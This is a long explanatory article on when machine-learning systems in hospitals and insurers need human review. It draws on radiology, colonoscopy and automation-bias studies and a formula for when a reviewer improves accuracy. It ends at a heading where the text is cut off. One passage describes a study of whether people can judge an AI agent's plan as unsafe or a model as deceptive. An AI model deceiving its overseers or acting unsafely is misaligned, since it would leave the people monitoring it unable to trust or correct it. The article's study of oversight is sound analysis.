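# When machine-learning systems in firms and hospitals need human oversight, and when they can run without it

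## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

A decision system is software built on machine learning that makes or recommends decisions on individual cases in an organization's daily work. It uses a model, a program that engineers have fitted to many past cases, to produce a score or a recommendation for each new one. Either a rule or a person then turns that output into an action. An insurer's rule, for example, might be to pay every claim with a fraud score below some number. When a person takes part, people say there is a "human in the loop". The phrase covers several arrangements, and the person may be there for different reasons, though insurers and lawmakers often use it as a reassurance.

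A chest X-ray and an insurance claim show the differences. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* that chest X-rays are the most common imaging examination in the world, and that rising demand has delayed reports in many health systems. They ran a silent trial of a tool meant to pick out the normal X-rays. In a silent trial, software reads real patients' X-rays but nobody acts on its output. In the insurance example, which is hypothetical, a driver sends an insurer a repair bill and photographs of a dented door. Insurance Journal (2026) reported a forecast by the claims company Crawford & Company that during 2026 more claims of this simple kind would go straight to approval without an adjuster, the employee who assesses claims.

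### From approving every case to reviewing none

In the strictest arrangement, a person must approve each case before the system's output takes effect. This is the narrow sense of "a human in the loop". In a hospital, for example, a tool may mark a film as normal and draft a report, but the report is not released until a radiologist has looked at the film and signed. At an insurer, an adjuster must approve each recommended payment before it is made.

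Under deferral, the system passes some cases to a person, usually because its confidence is low. The tool described in the Radiological Society of North America's (RSNA) *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* sorted films into "high-confidence normal" and everything else. A hospital could send out automatic reports for the high-confidence films and have radiologists read the rest. Similarly, an insurer could pay small, routine claims automatically and send unusual ones to an adjuster. The system then handles the confident cases without a person approving each one, but someone still has to set the confidence threshold. Louis Lind Plesner, a Danish radiologist, told RSNA that earlier studies had shown such tools could produce normal reports unaided, but that the right threshold was unknown, which led Plesner's team to study 1,961 patients from four hospitals.

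Deferral works only as well as the system recognizes its own limits. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in EU institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that a system will defer automatically. A system may register high uncertainty and still proceed if nobody built a way to hand the case over. Confident mistakes are worse because the system never refers them to a person. In an example from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness had pneumonia so faint on his X-ray that the software called the image normal. The clinical radiology report had also called it normal, and it took a CT scan to show the infection. Deferral would have missed this man's pneumonia, and there is no strong reason to think a radiologist's approval would have caught it.

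With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, it sends out reports and payments without waiting for approval, but a supervisor can recall one or stop them all. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines this arrangement causally, as one in which the process produces a decision by default and the human can prevent, modify or override it. This suggests a practical test, which is whether decisions continue while the person is away. At an insurer, claims would pile up if the person were in the loop, but the system would keep paying them if the person were on the loop.

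Human oversight is useful only if the person watching can tell that something is wrong and has the authority to act on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that monitoring needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones. For example, a sudden run of normal X-rays might mean that the tool reading them is faulty, or that a group of healthy recruits came in for their medicals. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for the person overseeing the system to have a formal right to halt all of it without fear of reprisal.

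Retrospective review comes after decisions have taken effect, and may cover all of them or a sample. The EDPS checklist gives 10% of the logs as an example and calls for the sample to include different outcomes. Hospitals need that variety because a team that rechecked only the films marked abnormal would never find a missed tumour. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study in which tutors commented on logs of students' conversations with an AI, classes this kind of checking as a delayed form of being on the loop. The delay matters more for a missed cancer, which keeps growing, than for an insurance underpayment, which the insurer can make up the next month.

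Finally, the human can be out of the loop (some writers say "off"), meaning that no one reviews the system's output. Medical laboratories already work this way every day. At a debate that Carey reported in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, a chest radiologist pointed out that no pathologist re-verifies an automated white blood cell count. Eun Kyoung Hong of Stanford said that doing the same with X-rays would require no hallucinated findings, consistent performance across every finding, and a clear legal framework.

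Whether a human is in the loop depends on how the task is defined. *Humans in the Loop*, by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), uses the example of a lift. If the task is moving the car up and down, no human has been in the loop since the lift operators left, but if it includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. Similarly, a family doctor who receives an automatic "normal" report and orders a CT scan anyway is outside the loop of reading the film but inside the loop of treating the patient. The paper deliberately uses a narrow definition, which covers only people involved in a single, particular decision and so leaves out those who designed the system or chose its training data. The definition does include an overseer who could intervene in the decision, and it does not require that person to be competent.

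Almost everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) said that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to humans on the loop. One, speaking of the energy industry, described building confidence in a system and then seeing how to "incrementally release the human". In insurance, Crawford expects automatic approvals, while the reinsurer Swiss Re leaves decision-making authority with people, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*.

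### The other human in the loop

Engineers also use the phrase for training a model with the help of human responses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to this machine-learning tradition and to two others, aviation, where the human prevents harm, and autonomous weapons, where the human authorizes grave actions. In active learning, a common form of this training, the model selects the cases where its predictions are least certain, a person supplies the right answers, and the model learns from them.

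Labelling films to train a model can look to a radiologist exactly like handling cases the model defers, because both involve reading films the model is uncertain about. A label is used to change the model, perhaps years after the patient went home, while an answer to a deferred case decides what happens to the patient that day. The same answer can serve both purposes, but a vendor who promises "radiologists in the loop" may mean only that radiologists labelled the training films.

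Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, think the usual wording hides who is in charge. They would keep "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the software drives the decision and people correct or guide it, such as fraud detection, where software flags transactions and people confirm the flags. They use "AI-in-the-loop" when a physician chooses a treatment plan from software-generated candidates. They consider accuracy a fair measure when the software decides, but when the physician decides, they would measure how patients fare with the software in use.

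### What the person is there for

Lawmakers who demand a human in the loop rarely say what they want the human to do, and Crootof and colleagues regard this as the root of much bad regulation. They list nine roles, which can overlap:

- corrective: making decisions more accurate, by catching plain errors, fitting a general recommendation to particular circumstances, or countering bias
- resilience: taking over when the system breaks down, or stopping it
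- justificatory: giving reasons that the affected person can accept or contest
- dignitary: sparing people the experience of being handled as a data record
- accountability: bearing legal or moral responsibility for the outcome
- stand-in: showing that somebody has done something about the risk, whether or not it works
- friction: slowing the system down
- "warm body": keeping a human in a job
- interface: helping people to use the system and understand its results

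Some of these purposes are admirable and some are not, and they require different powers. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A person who gives honest reasons must understand how the system reached its result but need not be able to change it, and a person who takes the blame only has to be present.

A form of human oversight can serve one purpose well and fail at another. Suppose a radiologist signs several films a minute, all marked normal by a machine-learning tool. The hospital has accountability because a named doctor signed each report. It is much less clear that anyone is catching errors, because people tend to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. An audit of last month's insurance claims may reveal that the model consistently underpays for hail damage, which an adjuster looking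 at one claim at a time could easily miss, but the audit does not give any claimant an explanation or a hearing. An employee who telephones a claimant to explain a refusal, with no power to reopen the case, may offer some courtesy but cannot correct a mistake.

The need for human review also depends on whether the decision is in the person's favor. If software wrongly approves a small insurance claim, the insurer loses some money, and the customer is unlikely to want reasons. A wrongful refusal harms the customer, who may well want reasons and a person to argue with. Under a Florida bill, *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), insurers could use AI to help process claims, but qualified people would have to make any decision to deny or reduce one. With X-rays, by contrast, a mistake in the patient's favor is the one that harms them. Hospitals most want to automate "normal" results, but a patient wrongly told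 that their X-ray is normal has no reason to appeal.

### Why the strengths do not simply add up

The clearest case for having a human correct a system's errors comes from Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to find benefit fraud. MIDAS flagged people and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check. When no answer came, it charged them with fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit cited by Crootof and colleagues found that 93% of the fraud findings made without a human were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human reviewed. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

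The gap is large, although the reviewed cases may have differed from the others to begin with. Even so, an error rate of 44% is far too high for accusations of fraud. The EDPS checklist would support another conclusion, that a system needing frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be used until it is fixed.

Adding a person to a machine-learning system does not necessarily combine the strengths of both, because each changes how the other behaves. A slow human can cancel the machine's speed, and a fast machine can leave the human no time to consider the context. The instinct to add a person comes from assuming that the pair will have the machine's speed and consistency and the human's understanding of context. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that engineers once used to divide up work.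 The lists may be accurate, but they leave out how the two affect each other.

One example is a car that drives itself until something unexpected appears. Handing control to the human at that moment can leave too little time to act, even though people improvise better than the car does. In sixteen known crashes, Tesla's Autopilot switched off less than one second before impact, which left a human formally in charge but unable to do anything. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators and the equipment both contributed. The operators took steps that uncovered the reactor core, but their instruments showed an open valve as closed, and none showed whether water covered the core.

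Combinations of humans and machines can still succeed. Crootof and colleagues note that, for a time, teams of humans and chess programs beat both humans and programs playing alone. They argue that a good combination has to be designed, and that merely adding a person is not enough.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained much of the difficulty forty years earlier. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about chemical plants and flight decks, where automatic controls ran the process and a human operator stood by. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, take "irony" in her paper to mean a solution that makes the problem bigger. Designers automate because they think the operator is unreliable, but they leave that same operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate, in practice watching the machine and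 taking over when it fails.

People are bad at keeping watch. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody must notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that the organization installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, yet asks the operator to judge whether it has decided correctly. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" for the human monitor.

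Taking over, by contrast, goes wrong because skills fade without use and rarely needed knowledge becomes hard to recall. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again (later research calls this skill erosion). Yet the machine hands over control when something unusual has happened, which is when the operator needs more skill than average. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had acquired under manual control, and that the next generation of operators would not have them. The most successful systems, which hardly ever need a human, may therefore need the greatest investment in human training, which Bainbridge calls perhaps the final irony.

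Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and not all of it applies to offices and radiology departments, where a film does not change while the radiologist thinks and a claim can wait until the next day. Bainbridge accepted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, which is somewhat encouraging for systems that defer cases to people. The paper's argument about knowledge applies better, because an adjuster who sees only the claims the system could not handle loses much of the everyday experience of what an ordinary claim looks like. Bainbridge's remedy was to give operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if managers found that idea laughable.

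Either remedy costs money, and so does review. While a radiologist confirms normal films, other patients wait for their results, and the confirmation may add nothing or may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Removing the radiologist also carries a risk, which may not become apparent until the tool is given a film it cannot interpret. In which cases, then, does human review help enough to justify the money and time?

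## Does human review make a system's decisions better?

For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an X-ray is normal, three numbers are enough to work out whether a reviewer makes the results more accurate. Let *e* be the system's error rate, the share of all cases it gets wrong. Let *h* be the share of those errors that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of the system's correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always puts it right and overriding a right one always creates an error. Review therefore changes accuracy by

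*e·h − (1 − e)·f*

Suppose a radiologist overrides 40% of a system's errors and 3% of its correct answers. If the system is wrong in 20% of cases, then in 10,000 cases the radiologist corrects 800 of its 2,000 errors and spoils 240 of its 8,000 correct answers, so review raises accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. If engineers then improve the system until it is wrong in 5% of cases, and the radiologist overrides at the same rates, the radiologist corrects 200 of 500 errors and spoils 285 of 9,500 correct answers. Review now lowers accuracy by 0.85 points because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil.

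Review helps only when *h/f* is greater than *(1 − e)/e*, the number of correct answers the system gives for every wrong one. The radiologist's *h/f* is 40 to 3, or about 13, so review stops helping once the system's error rate, *e*, drops below about 7%.

| System's error rate | *h/f* must exceed | Change in accuracy with *h* = 40%, *f* = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | +5.6 points |
| 10% | 9 | +1.3 points |
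| 5% | 19 | −0.85 points |
| 1% | 99 | −2.6 points |

Almost any reviewer can improve a bad enough system. Michigan's MIDAS system was wrong so often on its own that a reviewer deciding by coin toss would have improved its fraud findings. To improve a good system, a reviewer must be very selective about when to override it. A reviewer who ignores its output and decides every case afresh replaces the system's accuracy with their own. The number of overrides is a poor measure of whether review helps. At the 5% error rate, the radiologist makes 485 overrides, which might look like diligent work, but 285 of them are mistakes.

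The formula assumes that *h* and *f* are fixed and that all errors are equally serious, and neither assumption is quite true. The errors that remain after engineers improve a system are probably harder to spot, so *h* may fall along with *e*, and review would then stop helping sooner. A hospital may also reasonably accept some loss of accuracy to avoid missed tumours, and that trade-off bears on which decisions to hand over.

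### What the experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments measured different things, the paper converted their results into 370 effect sizes on a common scale, Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

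In the experiments, people and machine-learning systems together did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

A hospital deciding whether to buy software for its doctors needs to know whether doctors using the software do better than doctors alone. If it is deciding whether to keep a doctor checking the software, it needs to know whether the two together do better than the software alone. The results of this second comparison depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better separately. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

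In two tasks run by the same experimenters, participants saw a case together with the AI's prediction and then gave their own answer. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in both tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI's error rate was 27% on both tasks, so the difference came from *h* and *f*. To gain 17 percentage points on the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they changed any correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

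The estimated effect of combining people and AI also depended on the kind of task. It was negative when people had to choose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and positive when they created something, such as text or images (g = 0.19). The gain for creative tasks rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance. Reviewing scans and claims mostly involves choosing among fixed options, the kind of task for which the estimate was negative.

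This evidence covers older systems, mostly predictive models from before language models came into wide use. The participants included doctors, but also students and online crowdworkers. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. Again, human–AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself, and it shrank to −0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues dropped outlying experiments. They checked the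 agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Since they accepted only peer-reviewed papers, many of the models are probably out of date. Still, finding the same pattern in a largely separate set of experiments makes it harder to attribute the first result to primitive software.

### Did people have a chance to learn?

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) object that the experiments in the 2024 collection were a poor test of what people can do. In a typical experiment, a participant came for a single session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never found out which answers were right. Participants probably couldn't learn when to trust the AI under those conditions. They were given the correct answer after each case in only 10 of the 74 studies.

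Berger and colleagues reanalyzed the same 370 effect sizes and found that human-AI combinations tended to do better in studies with feedback than in studies without it. The difference was 0.34, with an interval that just includes zero (−0.01 to 0.69). The contrast was sharper when the AI's answer came with an explanation. With explanations but no feedback, combinations did clearly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). With both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but it rests on only 24 effect sizes and the effect could still be zero. They interpret this to mean that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is.

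None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Their reanalysis gives good reason to doubt that people inevitably worsen the decisions of a system that outperforms them, but it is much weaker evidence that feedback would fix the problem.

Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in a laboratory. Berger and colleagues accept that people learn badly when feedback is late or noisy. A radiologist who clears a film may never hear that the patient had cancer, and an adjuster who rejects an honest claim may never learn of the mistake if the customer gives up.

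### How radiologists weighed a machine's opinion

Experts working in their own field might do better than crowdworkers judging hotel reviews. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays of past patients. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with predictions from an algorithm called CheXpert, or with both. CheXpert uses only the image to estimate the probability of each of several conditions. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

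The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved about 18% of the way towards them, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the algorithm lacked, did improve their accuracy modestly. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal combination of radiologist and algorithm would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

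The average hid effects in opposite directions. Seeing CheXpert's prediction helped radiologists when it gave a condition a probability close to zero, but made them do worse when the probability was intermediate. They also did worse with the prediction when they would have been confident without it that the condition was absent.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how a radiologist combines two sources of evidence:

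*log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (radiologist's own log odds)*

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Ideal readers would set both weights to 1 and count only the evidence from the AI that adds to what they already know. The radiologists instead gave the AI's evidence far too little weight (*b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88), which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same film.

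The predictions did harm because radiologists counted the same evidence twice. Underweighting alone cannot explain the harm, since someone who moves too little in the right direction benefits less from the advice but ends up no worse off than before. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts this patient's chance at 30%. The algorithm reports 40%. If the radiologist treats this as an independent opinion, the rise from 10% to 40% multiplies the odds by six and would move the radiologist's estimate from 30% to 72%. Even at the weight of 0.26, the estimate rises to about 41%. But the algorithm's figure may be based on the same shadow, in which case the radiologist has learned very little. In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates when the algorithm gave probabilities between 20% and 60%, whereas an ideal reader would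 on average have lowered them.

Given how these radiologists behaved, the best arrangement would be to send most films either to the algorithm alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the algorithm's prediction. If missing a condition is serious enough, 51% of cases should involve a radiologist, usually without the prediction. This is an unusual form of deferral, because the hospital would hide the prediction from the person who receives the case. Hiding it would take no extra time, since seeing the predictions slowed the radiologists slightly.

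CheXpert dates from 2019, and radiologists would have less private information to add to software that also read the patient's history. The calculation also treats each condition separately, whereas a radiologist looks for many at once. It assumes that radiologists would keep making the same weighting errors, though training might change that.

### Algorithm aversion

Giving a machine's advice too little weight resembles algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it has proved better than human judgment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that the aversion is often stronger among experts. It also describes an opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people are more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a person.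 Which tendency appears depends on the setting.

A reviewer who distrusts a system overrides more of its answers, both right and wrong, so aversion tends to raise both *h* and *f*. Automation bias lowers both. A distrustful reviewer may do far more good than a trusting one when the system is often wrong, but the trusting reviewer at least does no damage when it is nearly always right. Telling staff to be more sceptical of a system, without telling them where it tends to fail, may therefore make decisions worse.

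*Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) recommends a known remedy, which is to let people adjust the algorithm's output slightly so that they are more willing to use it. Some of these adjustments will make correct answers wrong. A tight limit on their size would contain the damage when the output is a number, such as a house price, but a yes-or-no answer can't be adjusted slightly.

People can apparently think well of a system and still give its advice too little weight. Only 16% of the radiologists thought the algorithm was inaccurate, and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice, so aversion may not explain why they underused its advice.

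### Doctors and AI together

In a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, Liu and colleagues found much the same as Vaccaro and colleagues had found across many fields. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which summarizes the review, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinician-AI teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one finished and then handed the case to the other. This conflicts somewhat with the radiology experiment, in which seeing the prediction and the film together brought no average gain. The difference suggests that the best arrangement varies with the task.

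According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the review also found that the teams did not outperform the AI alone. In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors used the review to argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, keeping a physician to correct its errors will probably make care worse. They attribute this partly to algorithm aversion, which they say appears in about 75% of studies on the subject.

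By 2017, chess programs playing alone had overtaken even the best teams of humans and programs, which had once beaten them. The formula predicts this kind of reversal, because a human has little to correct when the program rarely errs.

The essay's argument is sound where its condition holds. It is less clear that the condition holds in ordinary medicine, because most of the evidence that AI outperforms physicians comes from simulated cases, as its authors acknowledge. Two of them also have financial interests in medical AI, as one runs the company Curai Health and another has investments in Curai Health and OpenAI.

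Other reviews of medical research are more mixed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians working with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, and called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. Most of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported benefits from human-AI teams, but they usually measured short-term task performance and seldom measured patient outcomes.

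### Where assistance helped: colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyzes the video live and draws a green box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor then looks more closely and decides what to remove. In trials, doctors had found adenomas in more patients when they used the software, but most studies of everyday practice had not shown a benefit.

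*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports on a much larger test, covering more than 334,000 procedures in hospitals for US veterans. The Veterans Health Administration equipped 42 randomly selected facilities with computer-aided detection devices between October 2022 and February 2023, and 97 others served as controls. The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the equipped facilities and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the control facilities.

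GI & Hepatology News reported in *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* that detection rose by a similar amount at every level of skill, even among doctors who already found adenomas in more than 65% of patients. Dominitz had expected the weaker doctors to benefit most. Doctors did not remove noticeably more harmless tissue, and where records allowed a check, they did not take longer over the examination. Half of those who answered a survey still thought the device raised too many false alarms. Calafiore (2026) reported in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that 40% saw no effect on their own detection rate, so doctors' impressions are evidently not a reliable way to judge whether a tool works.

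The study does not show whether the extra adenomas would have mattered. The researchers had no data on polyp size, and doctors at facilities with the device did not find significantly more cancers. The researchers also could not determine whether doctors lose skill by relying on the device. The section on skill loss discusses a Polish study of that question.

The result also doesn't hold everywhere. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026) describes a randomized trial with experienced examiners in Germany that found no significant difference in adenoma detection, though the trial may have been unable to detect a small difference. The veterans' study is far larger and deserves more weight, at least for hospitals like those it covered.

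The study compared doctors who had software with doctors who did not, which is the less demanding of the two comparisons and the one in which AI usually helps. It had no group in which the software worked alone, since the software cannot steer a colonoscope or remove a polyp. The study is large and realistic evidence that the software helps doctors. It does not show that human review improves a system's decisions, so an insurer could not cite it as a reason to keep an adjuster checking automatic payments.

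### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what they compared and in whether the people or the software were stronger. The rest depends largely on whether people and software make the same mistakes. If they do, *h* will be close to zero however skilled the reviewer is. For example, the software and the clinical report both missed the same faint pneumonia.

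The colonoscopy device helps because it can mark a polyp the doctor has overlooked. The doctor can check the spot at once, and a pathologist can later examine whatever the doctor removes, so a false alarm is fairly easy to recognize. A radiologist who sees "40%" beside a chest film has no comparable way to check the number.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. When the person and the AI rely on largely separate information, even people who weigh the AI's advice imperfectly benefit from it. As the AI improves, the benefit shrinks, and eventually the AI does better alone because the harm from people misusing its advice outweighs the value of their own information. A reviewer therefore helps most when they have information the system lacks, such as what the patient said that morning.

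*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how far people's mistakes overlap with AI's. The study collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions that were difficult for both people and AI, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. The committees were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. The committee was right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%.

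These figures fit the formula, even though not all the questions were yes-or-no. The model's error rate was 34.7%. The committees were right on about 37% of the questions the model got wrong, and wrong on about 24% of those it got right. The ratio of these two rates was about 1.5, and it would have had to be about 1.9 for the committees to match the model's accuracy. Replacing the model's answers with the committees' would therefore have lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. Someone who always knew whether to believe the model or the committees would have reached 78.0%, almost 13 points above the model alone.

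Nobody has that knowledge, and Shi and colleagues found it difficult to approximate. They tried many rules for choosing between the two answers, most of them based on how confident each party was. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination of data and method, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better party alone. A deferring system is supposed to ask for help when its confidence is low, but in these tests the confidence scores were not informative enough to make that worthwhile.

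Shi and colleagues also tried giving people help from the AI before they answered. In one version, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification. The committees' accuracy rose by 7.3 points on questions the model got right, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions it got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, so the total alone would not have shown that people were correcting far fewer of the model's errors.

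The comparison was not randomized, so the help may not account for the whole drop. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a smaller experiment on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, the kind a system would pass to a person. Showing people the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could easily have been chance.

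## Why do reviewers miss the machine's mistakes?

Reviewers often overlook a system's errors, even when the system has failed completely. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but arranged for its answers to be 90% right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and 0% in the last. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a visual trace from a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction.

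The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every answer the AI gave in the last block was wrong, so the physicians overrode 58% of its errors. That share is *h* in the formula for whether review helps. Random guessing would have overridden 50%. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

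Half of the physicians gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. These unaided answers did not get worse from block to block, so neither harder recordings nor tiredness explains the decline. From the second block on, the physicians did better with the AI than it would have done alone, but worse than they had unaided. Their confidence in their own first answers began to fall before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians mistakenly doubted their own judgment instead of the AI's.

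Few real systems would fall from 90% to zero within forty cases. A slower or more irregular failure would probably be harder to notice, although a doctor at work can also examine the patient. The experiment shows that reviewers can miss a failure, but this can happen for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Automation bias

The most direct way to measure automation bias is to give people deliberately wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

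| Radiologists | Ratings correct when the advice was right | Ratings correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these mammograms wrong. The gap between the columns somewhat overstates the harm from bad advice, because part of it comes from good advice raising the figures in the first column.

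Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may make their errors more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

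Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those with the flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference averaged 14 percentage points over all six cases (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on average in the other three. Participants didn't have to look at the recommendations, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have with none.

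Researchers plant errors because real ones may be too rare to study. Their trials therefore measure how people respond to wrong advice, which is only part of what a hospital needs to know. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* examined errors that a model made without any being planted. Physicians used written scan reports to classify deposits in the arteries of the neck, with and without a model called DeepSeek-R1. Of 800 readings by junior physicians, 33 (4.1%) were right without the model and wrong with it. In the same readings, their most common mistake fell from 88 instances to 21 when they used the model. Automation bias was present, but the model corrected many more errors than it introduced. Most of the new errors were in borderline cases, where the report's wording was ambiguous and a physician had little reason to insist on a different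 answer.

### Attention when errors are rare

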